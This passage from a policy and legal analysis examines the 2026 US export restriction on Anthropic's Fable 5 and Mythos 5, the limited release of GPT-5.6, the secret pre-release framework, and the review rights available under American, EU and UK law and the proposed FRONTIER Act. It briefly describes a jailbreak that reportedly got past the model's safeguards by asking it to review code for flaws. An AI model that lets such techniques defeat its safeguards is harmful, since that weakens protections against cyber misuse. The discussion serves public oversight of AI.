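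There is better evidence for the halt than for the explanations of it. Transformer also reported the halt, and in August members of Congress began asking why the assessments had stopped, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The halt meant that the government's main civilian tester could not publish its own view of the Anthropic models during the dispute over them, and its published assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was no substitute for one.

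### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for the general public, while Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards, according to a Reuters report on TechCentral.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explained that this applied anywhere in the world and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to a passage quoted by News Times (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that night, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

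Anthropic had very little time to respond. In *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, El-Mallawany (2026), a lawyer at the nonprofit Protect Democracy, states under oath that the worldwide suspension came within ninety minutes of the directive. Protect Democracy's earlier request for government records says Commerce set a ninety-minute deadline. Anthropic's public statement that evening did not mention a deadline.

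Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. Commerce has often sent such letters to American companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to an article in Just Security, but Mayer Brown called their use for AI models unprecedented. The public saw the letter's text only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June, as an essay in the Harvard Law Review noted. Until then, the government had done little more than confirm the letter's existence, through a US official in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

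Lutnick's letter gave a legal justification, citing laws that let the government control civilian technology if an adversary's military could use it for intelligence purposes, and he warned of civil and criminal penalties (PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*). HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* identified one provision, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies. These citations explain which power Commerce was using, but not what officials had learned about the models that made the restriction necessary three days after launch.

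### The jailbreak

The public knows the government's factual reason mainly through Anthropic, which opposed the decision. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company understood that officials had heard of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around the safeguards that stop the model from helping with dangerous tasks. Anthropic said the government had provided only verbal evidence. The technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws.

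Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, prompted the letter by raising concerns with the White House. If that report is right, the warning that led to the restriction came from a company executive, even though the government had its own testers.

Anthropic disputed both the finding and the remedy. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and it claimed that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also argued that a narrow jailbreak would not justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people, because no developer can make a model completely resistant to such techniques. It warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, hardly any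 new model could go on sale.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but others also criticised the government's response. The R Street Institute quoted a cybersecurity researcher who had reviewed the findings and said that the people testing the model were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". She thought the government's response had damaged national defence. Her objection is more useful than most of the criticism that week because it addresses the evidence directly. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the move "baffling" because the administration was loosening controls on advanced chips for China while cutting off allies from Anthropic's models. That is a good argument that the policy was inconsistent, but it does not show that the jailbreak was harmless.

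Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Officials may have had intelligence they could not share, for example about a foreign group trying to use the model. But secrecy is a weak reason for withholding the technical details from Anthropic, which built the model and had apparently already seen the technique. If Commerce had told Anthropic in writing what the jailbreak made possible and why other models could not do the same, the company could have answered the claim or fixed the fault.

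### What Congress learned

On 18 June, a bipartisan group of House members reportedly wrote to Lutnick asking for the directive's legal and technical basis and the criteria for restoring access. Tech Jack Solutions, which described the letter, had not confirmed the signatories' names against the letter's text.

The clearest official account came in July, after the restrictions had ended. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Such a review could have let officials outside Commerce put any disagreement in writing.

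Kessler also told Congress that the restrictions were based on national security concerns. The MLex headline *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* attributes a further purpose to him. Setting industry standards is a much broader aim than stopping one jailbreak and would normally call for a rule that applies to every developer.

Anthropic complied and negotiated. Export-control law determines whether it could have gone to court instead. Its foreign customers were in a weaker position because they had lost access and had no part in the negotiations. They included the European Union, which Anthropic had offered access to Mythos only days before the directive, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

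### Why did the government lift the restrictions?

On 26 June, Anthropic announced that the government had allowed it to release Mythos 5 to some trusted US organisations. El-Mallawany described the list of organisations as non-public. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable for a few more days. Clearing the version with weaker safeguards first makes some sense if officials cared most about who was using the technology, since a short list of known organisations is easier to supervise than the general public, but nobody in government publicly gave that reason.

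Commerce withdrew the restrictions entirely on 30 June in another letter from Lutnick, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Chatham House's account of that letter gives no reason for the change. Anthropic may have fixed the weakness, or officials may have decided it was less serious than they had thought. Transformer reported a political explanation, in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

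The missing explanation also matters to people outside Anthropic. A hospital that feared cyberattacks might have supported the original restriction and wanted to know why removing it was safe.

### GPT-5.6

The government treated OpenAI differently. In late June the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. An unnamed source told CNN that the reason was the model's advanced capabilities, which OpenAI and the administration considered "on par" with those of Mythos (Gold, in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*).

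OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it was limiting the release at the government's request. It had shown officials the models' capabilities beforehand and given them details of the chosen partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff on 25 June that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to a memo reported by The Information. He later wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

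OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step towards making the model widely available. The government approved the wider release in July. Transformer reported that CAISI had only a peripheral role in both the delay and the approval.

The White House made a request, so OpenAI had no order to appeal. Formally, the company had chosen to limit its own product. But two weeks earlier Commerce had shown that it could act against a developer without notice, so OpenAI had good reason to agree. The public explanation came from OpenAI, which could say why it had cooperated but not what the government required before approving a customer.

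The government may have issued an order to Anthropic but only a request to OpenAI because Fable 5 was already on sale, whereas OpenAI could limit GPT-5.6 before launch. But the administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic, after the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year. Because the government published no detailed reasons, people can't compare the two cases as they could Froman's decisions on Apple and Samsung. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that supports AI safety rules, complained to CNN about an "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless approach" in the Fable case.

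### Did the government overrule its own testers?

There is good evidence that government testers examined the Anthropic models, but no public evidence of what they advised. Anthropic said in its statement that the US government and UK AISI were among the organisations that spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before launch. Transformer wrote that CAISI seemed to have tested "the model itself" days before Anthropic took it offline, and that CAISI's head, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on its capabilities.

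Transformer concluded that the tests had little influence. It attributed the outcome to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Bessent, Wiles and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. It also reported that Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials on the Monday after officials first responded. This account is plausible, but it relies heavily on people who did not speak publicly, and the signed letter shows only that Lutnick took formal responsibility.

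These facts don't settle whether the government departed from CAISI's advice. CAISI may have warned officials about the jailbreak, in which case the restriction followed its advice. If it found no reason to hold the models back, the restriction was stricter than its advice. If it still had doubts at the end of June, lifting the restrictions could have been more lenient than its advice. It is also quite possible that CAISI supplied measurements and never made a recommendation, in which case there was no departure.

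Anthropic wrote that pre-launch tests showed that Fable's safeguards were much more effective than those of any earlier model. The company was giving its own summary of work by several organisations, and it did not say whether the government's testers agreed.

The companies' technical documents are not much more helpful. According to Transformer, the documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's two models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found fewer problems because it has a smaller budget and staff, or it may have reported its findings privately.

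### The framework that only some companies can read

The executive order's voluntary framework could have made later decisions easier to understand, but the administration did not plan to publish it, according to three unnamed sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that a White House official had said on 3 August that the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies on 4 August.

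The executive order classifies the testing process but not the framework. The White House official responded that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Some secrecy is reasonable, because if the NSA published its tests, developers could train models to score below the threshold, and foreign governments could learn which abilities most worried American officials. But under the order, the framework is also expected to cover things like confidentiality and how to choose trusted partners. It is much harder to see how an adversary could use a general description of those rules.

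The secrecy also affects developers outside the group. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. A small developer would struggle to predict whether the framework would cover its next model. Even if the government later gave reasons for its decision, the developer would need to see the rules to check whether officials had followed them.

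The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the framework was voluntary "in name only". The June decisions give this some support, because OpenAI waited for government approval even though no one cited a law requiring it. They do not prove it, because both decisions came before the framework was finished, and no developer is publicly known to have suffered for refusing to take part.

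### The suit over the framework

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four federal offices for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the arrangement. It filed the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. By the end of the month it had received no records. The Office of the National Cyber Director had replied that it needed more than 20 days, and the Treasury and the Commerce bureau responsible for exports had not acknowledged the request.

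Protect Democracy sued on 1 September (Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It sought a court order for the unclassified records by 30 September, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. The two sides reached an agreement that month, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The government still declined to produce the key documents, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported.

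Its letter of 30 October withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the accompanying index, which lists each record without revealing its contents:

- The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it on several grounds, including national security.
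- A seven-page draft executive order from 24 May is the only record that the government identified as covering the framework's legal authority. It withheld the draft under an exemption for confidential advice within the executive branch.
- The other 28 records are emails to AI companies and one Commerce letter. They identify trusted partners that the government had cleared to use a covered model before release, and they run from 25 June to 17 September.

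The earliest date in the third group is the day of Altman's memo about approval "customer by customer", and the government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists. The index does not name the companies or models, but it is official evidence that the government was clearing individual users in writing. Before the index, the public had only the companies' announcements and reports from unnamed sources.

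The national security exemption covers properly classified information, so the claim is hard to reconcile with the official's August remark implying that the framework was unclassified. Officials might have classified it later, or the remark might have referred to only part of the material. A judge can examine that question, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed in early November.

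Even a complete victory for Protect Democracy would leave the main question unanswered. Its narrowed request covers the framework, the trusted partners, the legal authority and the terms of a related programme for sharing information about software flaws, but not CAISI's test results or advice. The Freedom of Information Act also applies only to existing records, so it cannot make officials write an explanation for a decision they never explained.

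### CAISI after the summer

If two former officials are right, CAISI (now renamed CAISSI) had lost some of its independence in practice by November. They told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current employees, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

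Other changes are less disputed. The centre's director had left within days of starting in April, his replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The centre still received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and it had stopped publishing research.

Critics feared that closer ties to the White House would let officials alter or suppress findings. Others thought they could bring the centre more money and prominence. That argument is serious because the centre reportedly had little influence in June, when it was further from the president. But both could happen, with officials paying more attention to the testers' advice while the testers became more careful about what they wrote down.

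The centre's role had also become less clear. In September Trump asked the leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact, and the companies were promoting their own outside evaluators. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what part government testing was supposed to play.

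## What does existing law require when a government blocks or permits an AI model?

Existing law usually gives a developer some right to an explanation when a government blocks its model, but almost nobody has that right when a government allows a release despite a warning. The European Union has the clearest rules, because the European Commission must state its grounds when it restricts a model. American agencies must normally explain their decisions too, but the export-control law that the Commerce Department used in June 2026 exempts the department from that duty. In Britain, no statute provides for a government decision on release, so there is none to explain.

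### The ordinary American rule

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets people ask a federal court to set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Courts use those words to enforce a duty to give reasons. The duty is older than the Act, and *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (Pierce, 2026) traces it back more than a century.

The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had cancelled a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. It expected manufacturers to fit belts that drivers could detach, so it doubted that the requirement would save many lives. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the agency had not adequately explained its decision, partly because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must examine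 the relevant data and show "a rational connection between the facts found and the choice made" (quoted in Pierce).

Under *State Farm*, a court looks at the evidence the agency had when it made its decision, so the case covers many departures from expert advice even though it has no special rule for them. Suppose an agency's own testers reported that a jailbreak exposed only minor flaws, and the agency blocked the model anyway. Its lawyers would have to point to something in the record that justified the decision, and they could not rely on a new reason first offered in court.

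### Why export controls escape the rule

The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts nearly everything done under that law from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the requirement for public comment on new rules and the entire chapter on judicial review. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, described licensing decisions under an earlier export law as final and unreviewable.

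The two exceptions concern penalties. If Anthropic had ignored the June letter, Commerce would have had to offer it a formal hearing, the only procedure the Act guaranteed, before imposing a civil fine. Anthropic gave up that hearing by obeying the letter.

Section 4821 requires the president to give two congressional committees advance notice of changes to the export regulations, with an explanation of their purpose. A letter to one company does not amend the regulations, so Commerce could restrict Anthropic without sending that explanation.

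Commerce's own regulations fill part of the gap. Officials who intend to refuse a licence must tell the applicant why, as far as national security allows, and give it a chance to respond. A company can also appeal many decisions to the under secretary who runs the export bureau. An appeal would have been awkward for Anthropic because the commerce secretary, who is the under secretary's boss, had signed the letter.

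A court can still decide whether Commerce acted completely outside its powers, but such a claim is very hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (D.C. Circuit, 2022), a Chinese company challenged its place on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that generally cannot receive American exports. Commerce had listed the company for using forced labour in Xinjiang. The company denied this and argued that Commerce had not given the specific facts its own regulations required. The judges replied that they had "no occasion to flyspeck an order's factual findings or explanation". A challenger must show that Commerce broke a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. An ordinary legal mistake is not enough, and judges defer even more when national security is involved.

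Moloney (2025) criticises the Entity List for poor transparency, long delays and limited review. The Commerce Department does publish its listings, so the Xinjiang company knew what it was accused of.

### The customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It sued the government on 23 June. In its complaint, quoted by War on the Rocks, Legion argues that the directive "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". It also relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

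The company has a good argument that giving people remote access to Fable is not an "export". A Fable user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer back, without seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call that a "release" of the technology. Mayer Brown cites three Commerce advisory opinions from between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January, as Rozenshtein noted, the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked that power.

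Commerce could answer that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability by training their own model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. This is a real concern, which Anthropic itself has raised. But export regulations already exclude a comparable case. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program in machine-readable form does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards to the original code.

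Legion might therefore win under ordinary review but lose under the *Changji Esquel* test, which requires more than a misreading of the statute. Its argument also rests partly on Commerce's regulations, and the D.C. Circuit doubted that an agency could ever exceed its powers by violating its regulations.

### Requests that leave nothing to appeal

A voluntary request is even harder for courts to review. The Administrative Procedure Act normally covers only final agency action, meaning a completed decision with legal consequences. When the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, OpenAI was legally free to refuse. The Supreme Court has also held that the president is not an "agency" under the Act, so a request from him personally would fall outside it.

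Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that no statute authorized. The administration avoided that legal test by keeping the June framework voluntary. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that the classified criteria for deciding which models the framework covers never go through public comment.

The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) noted that a company could apparently release its model after the 30-day review even if officials still had concerns, but might face legal and financial retaliation.

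Free-speech law offers one way to challenge a government request backed by a threat. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of objectionable books, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. The Supreme Court treated this as unlawful censorship even though the commission had no power to ban anything. The Court applied the same principle in 2024 to a New York official accused of pressing insurers to drop the National Rifle Association. A developer would have to be willing to sue, which OpenAI was not, and would have to show that officials had coerced it and that releasing a model counts as speech.

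### Ralls and the right to see unclassified evidence

The Constitution bars the federal government from taking someone's property without "due process of law", and a statute that limits judicial review does not necessarily remove that protection. The most useful precedent is the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). In March 2012, Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four Oregon wind-farm companies with sites near a US Navy installation. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of senior officials that screens foreign takeovers, found a threat to national security and stopped construction. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell. Neither he nor the committee had shown Ralls the evidence.

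The court ruled for Ralls. The National Law Review reported that due process required the government to tell the company about the action, give it the unclassified evidence officials had relied on and let it respond. The government could keep classified evidence secret. JD Supra stressed that the ruling was narrow because it let Ralls answer the evidence but not challenge the president's final decision. The government promptly complied, handing over a large quantity of documents and claiming executive privilege over parts of only two, according to Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*.

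Anthropic could have used this precedent to ask for a written account of the jailbreak, which it said officials had described only orally. The government would probably have replied that the danger was too urgent to hold a hearing first. Courts accept that argument in emergencies, but they usually expect a prompt hearing afterwards.

Identifying the property would be harder. Ralls already owned the wind farms when the government intervened. Anthropic owned a product that was already on sale, and Legion had a contract to use it. A developer whose model is still awaiting release has less basis for claiming a property interest, so a challenge over GPT-5.6 would have been weaker than one over Fable 5. The government could also cite old Supreme Court decisions holding that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries.

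*Ralls* is also poorly suited to departures from evaluators' recommendations, because it covers only the evidence that officials relied on. If government testers had cleared Fable 5 and Commerce had blocked it because of a tip from another company, Commerce could argue that it had not relied on the favourable test report. It would then not have to disclose the report, which is the document Anthropic would most want.

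Commerce lifted the restrictions a week after Legion sued, so there may be nothing left for a court to decide. Under *Ralls*, however, courts can still hear a case about a short-lived order if the same party might reasonably face the same treatment again. In the D.C. Circuit, an order lasting less than two years is usually short enough. Legion would need to show a realistic chance that Commerce will cut off its access again.

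### Is restricting a model a restraint on speech?

A "prior restraint" is a government order that forbids speech before it is published, and American courts presume such orders unconstitutional. If restricting a model counts as a prior restraint, the Constitution would impose much of the duty to give reasons that export law omits.

Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that if the First Amendment protects AI models, a licensing system for releasing them would be an administrative prior restraint. To be lawful, such a system needs clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and the government has to justify each refusal. The June directive would do badly on this test because Commerce published no standards for restricting or restoring access, and the law it acted under removes ordinary judicial review.

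Courts have not settled whether an AI model is speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged the export rules that required him to get a licence to publish his encryption program. The courts treated the program's source code as speech because people could read it and exchange ideas through it. The digital-rights group EFF, which was involved in that challenge, thinks restrictions on AI models raise the same problem, especially when officials impose them alone and without fair standards.

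Mark and Scher think the law probably protects the human-written algorithms used to train and run a model, but probably not the weights, since nobody uses billions of numbers to express an idea to another person. They would protect the text that a person produces with a model, much as the law protects other expressive tools. On this view, a ban on publishing a research paper would be much harder to defend than a ban on distributing weights.

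Later cases mostly favour the government. Courts have upheld limits on software that breaks copy protection, simulates nuclear reactions or helps people make untraceable guns. They did so largely because of what the software does, whether or not they regarded the code as speech. A restriction aimed at a model's ability to attack computer networks could get the same treatment. It would then only have to serve an important public interest. The government would not have to prove that disaster was nearly certain without it, which is the standard the Supreme Court applied when it let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers in 1971. But the Court has required permit systems that ignore the content of speech to have standards clear enough for judges to apply.

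That makes a pure speech claim uncertain for a model that companies offer over the internet. A retaliation claim may be stronger, because it does not depend on treating the model as speech. Anthropic had publicly refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, which a federal judge concluded was an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center. A similar claim against Commerce would depend on the department's motive. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had celebrated the directive. Neither fact proves retaliation, but a technical explanation written in June would have been the government's best defence.

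Anthropic chose to negotiate, and the law firm HSF Kramer suggested that other companies might also get faster and better results that way. For a developer losing customers every day, an 18-day negotiation is more attractive than a lawsuit lasting years. Because developers have this reason to negotiate, courts may rarely answer these questions.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has a law written for these decisions, the AI Act, which gives the European Commission power over general-purpose AI models. The Commission exercises this power through a department called the AI Office. An independent scientific panel advises the office and can warn it about dangerous models. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, so the EU courts have had very little time to interpret them.

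| Article | What it allows | What the Commission must explain |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | The panel can send the AI Office a reasoned alert about a model | Nothing, if it takes no action |
| 91 | The Commission can demand documents and information | The legal basis and purpose of the demand |
| 92 | The AI Office can evaluate a model and ask for access to it, including its source code | The legal basis, purpose and reasons for requesting access |
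| 93 | The Commission can require a provider to follow the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The exact grounds for the measure, because of Article 94 |

The panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons. It is a request for a closer look, so it comes at an earlier stage than a recommendation to block a release. The panel has no equivalent procedure for clearing a model.

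Under Article 93, the Commission "requests" measures, but it can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The article does not repeat that condition for restricting or recalling a model, and requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A provider would surely argue that the Commission needs at least as much evidence for the harsher step. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

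Article 94 gives providers the same procedural rights as the EU's general law on product safety checks. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before imposing it. In an emergency, the Commission can act immediately, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Anthropic reportedly had ninety minutes to comply with the American directive and no right to such a review afterwards.

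A provider can ask the General Court to annul a restriction and to suspend it while the case continues. The judges would check the law, the facts and the reasoning, but they usually leave complex technical judgements to the Commission unless it has made an obvious error. They have more power over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase. Customers who lose access would find it much harder to sue, because they must show that the decision affects them directly and individually.

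The *Pfizer* ruling on animal antibiotics could strengthen a provider's case if the Commission restricted a model contrary to a full scientific opinion, because the Commission would have to give reasons of comparable scientific quality.

### Must the Commission explain why it ignored an alert?

Articles 90 to 94 of the EU AI Act do not require the Commission to act on an alert; it "may" use its powers to assess the matter. The AI Office must tell a board of national representatives about any measures it takes, but need not report when it takes none.

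The Commission set up the panel in March 2025 through an implementing regulation, a lower-ranking law that fills in the details of the Act. It can set out how the panel adopts an alert and how the AI Office handles it, but it cannot require what the Act only permits. A reply from the AI Office to the panel would be useful, but much less so than a published decision that outsiders could challenge.

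EU competition law shows that the legislators could have gone further. If a company with a legitimate interest complains about a cartel and the Commission decides not to pursue the complaint, the company can obtain a formal rejection with reasons and challenge that decision in court. Under the AI Act, businesses that build products on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, but the Act does not entitle them to a reasoned answer.

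### Britain

In Britain, a court would have very little to review. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it tests models because developers agree to give it access. No statute empowers it to recommend or block a release. English courts can sometimes review public bodies that have no statutory powers, so a developer might be able to challenge a report that treated it unfairly, but winning would not change whether it could sell the model. If UK AISI warned ministers about a model and they did nothing, critics would struggle to identify a legal duty the ministers had broken, especially because English law has no general rule that public authorities must give reasons.

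### When a government does nothing

In all three systems, a government's decision to do nothing after a warning is much harder to challenge than an order to stop. Such a decision may lack the date, author and obvious injured party that an order has.

American courts presume that they cannot review an agency's choice not to enforce the law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death asked the FDA to stop states from using drugs in lethal injections that the agency had never approved for that purpose. The FDA refused, and the Supreme Court held that the decision was the agency's to make. In *State Farm*, the Court held that an agency that cancels an existing rule must justify the change more fully than one that never acted. Lifting the restrictions on Fable 5 looks more like cancelling a rule than declining to act, so without the export-control exemption, Commerce would probably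 have had to explain it. Commerce would not have had the same duty if it had never restricted the model.

Standing is the other obstacle. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge by doctors who thought the FDA had made an abortion drug too easy to obtain. They did not prescribe the drug, and the Court found their predictions of harm to themselves too speculative. A hospital worried about cyberattacks from a newly released model would face much the same objection.

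In the EU, a person can sue an institution for failing to adopt a measure only if the measure would have been addressed to them or would have directly and individually concerned them. The institution can usually end the case by stating its position within two months of a formal request. The courts have long refused to let private parties force the Commission to use its discretionary powers. A citizen who thinks the Commission mishandled an alert could complain to the European Ombudsman, who can ask for an explanation but cannot order the Commission to act.

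Courts have good reasons to be cautious, since an agency cannot pursue every danger and a judge who ordered it to act on one would be setting its priorities. Those reasons are weaker after an evaluator has tested a particular model and sent a warning, because officials already have the evidence and a written answer would take little effort. American law already requires an answer in some similar situations. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court could review the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars because campaigners had formally petitioned for a rule and the agency had turned them down. Nobody can use that route to make Commerce explain why it left a model unrestricted under export law, because section 4821 also removes the right to petition for a rule and the duty to explain a refusal.

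## What would the bills and proposals of 2026 require?

The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the US government to give written reasons for stopping a frontier model and for later lifting the restriction. It would not require the government to give reasons for not restricting a model after an evaluator's warning. Four other proposals from the same summer range from a test whose result the developer may disregard to a test whose result would determine whether the developer can release the model.

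Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Two other House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day. Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a plan for federal legislation in June, and Third Way, a centre-left think tank, called for mandatory vetting in August.

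| Proposal | Who evaluates | Who decides | What someone must write down | Who may appeal | Does a test result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Commerce secretary | Reasons for imposing, renewing or lifting an order | The developer, at a department hearing and then in federal court | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody; an incident triggers the power | Homeland security secretary | A report to Congress on each order | The company, to the secretary and to a federal appeals court | No, and a test alone cannot trigger an order |
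| Anthropic's framework | An independent evaluator that the developer engages | A government agency, perhaps only through a court | The evaluator's published review | The developer, in an expedited court case | An adverse result permits action but does not require it |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | The developer | The findings and the developer's response | Nobody, since the government decides nothing | No |
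| Third Way's memo | CAISI or licensed private verifiers | The same body | An evaluation that is as transparent as practicable | Not specified | Yes |

### How an emergency order would work

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model escaping human control, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or helping with a weapon that is not publicly available. "Imminent"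 means that the risk is present or impending.

The secretary would have to start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally have to receive notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem before the order is issued. If the secretary thinks the danger is too imminent to wait, the department would have to serve a written explanation with the order.

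The order must describe the source of the risk with "reasonable particularity". It must also state its preliminary basis, the restrictions, the timetable for complying with them and the criteria for lifting them. If the developer could remove the danger by changing something, the order must describe the change. Anthropic complained in June that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and a letter without such details would not meet these requirements.

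A provisional order lasts 45 days at most. The developer has 10 days to apply for an expedited hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from receiving the application to hold it and decide. The department must show the developer all the information it relied on, with no exception for classified material. It must also demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the bill does not define "adequate". The secretary may choose the hearing officer, so the developer would argue its case before the department that restricted it.

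The secretary can issue a final order only after deciding on the developer's application, or after the 10 days for applying pass without an application. If a developer applied on the tenth day and the secretary took the full 30 days to decide, the department would have five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one expired. If the secretary missed the deadline for deciding, the department would probably lose the restriction, because it cannot issue a second provisional order without materially different facts.

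A final order requires a full finding of imminent catastrophic risk, in a written statement that gives the facts and the principal reasons. The order expires after 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The secretary must lift the order when the developer meets the stated criteria or the risk is no longer imminent. If a developer asks for the order to be lifted, the secretary must answer within 14 days.

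Courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law or the secretary's authority under it was unconstitutional. The federal district court in Washington could then set aside a final order that was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, which is the ordinary American standard that export-control law removes. The losing side could appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted only 18 days, so under this bill they would have ended before a judge could examine the evidence.

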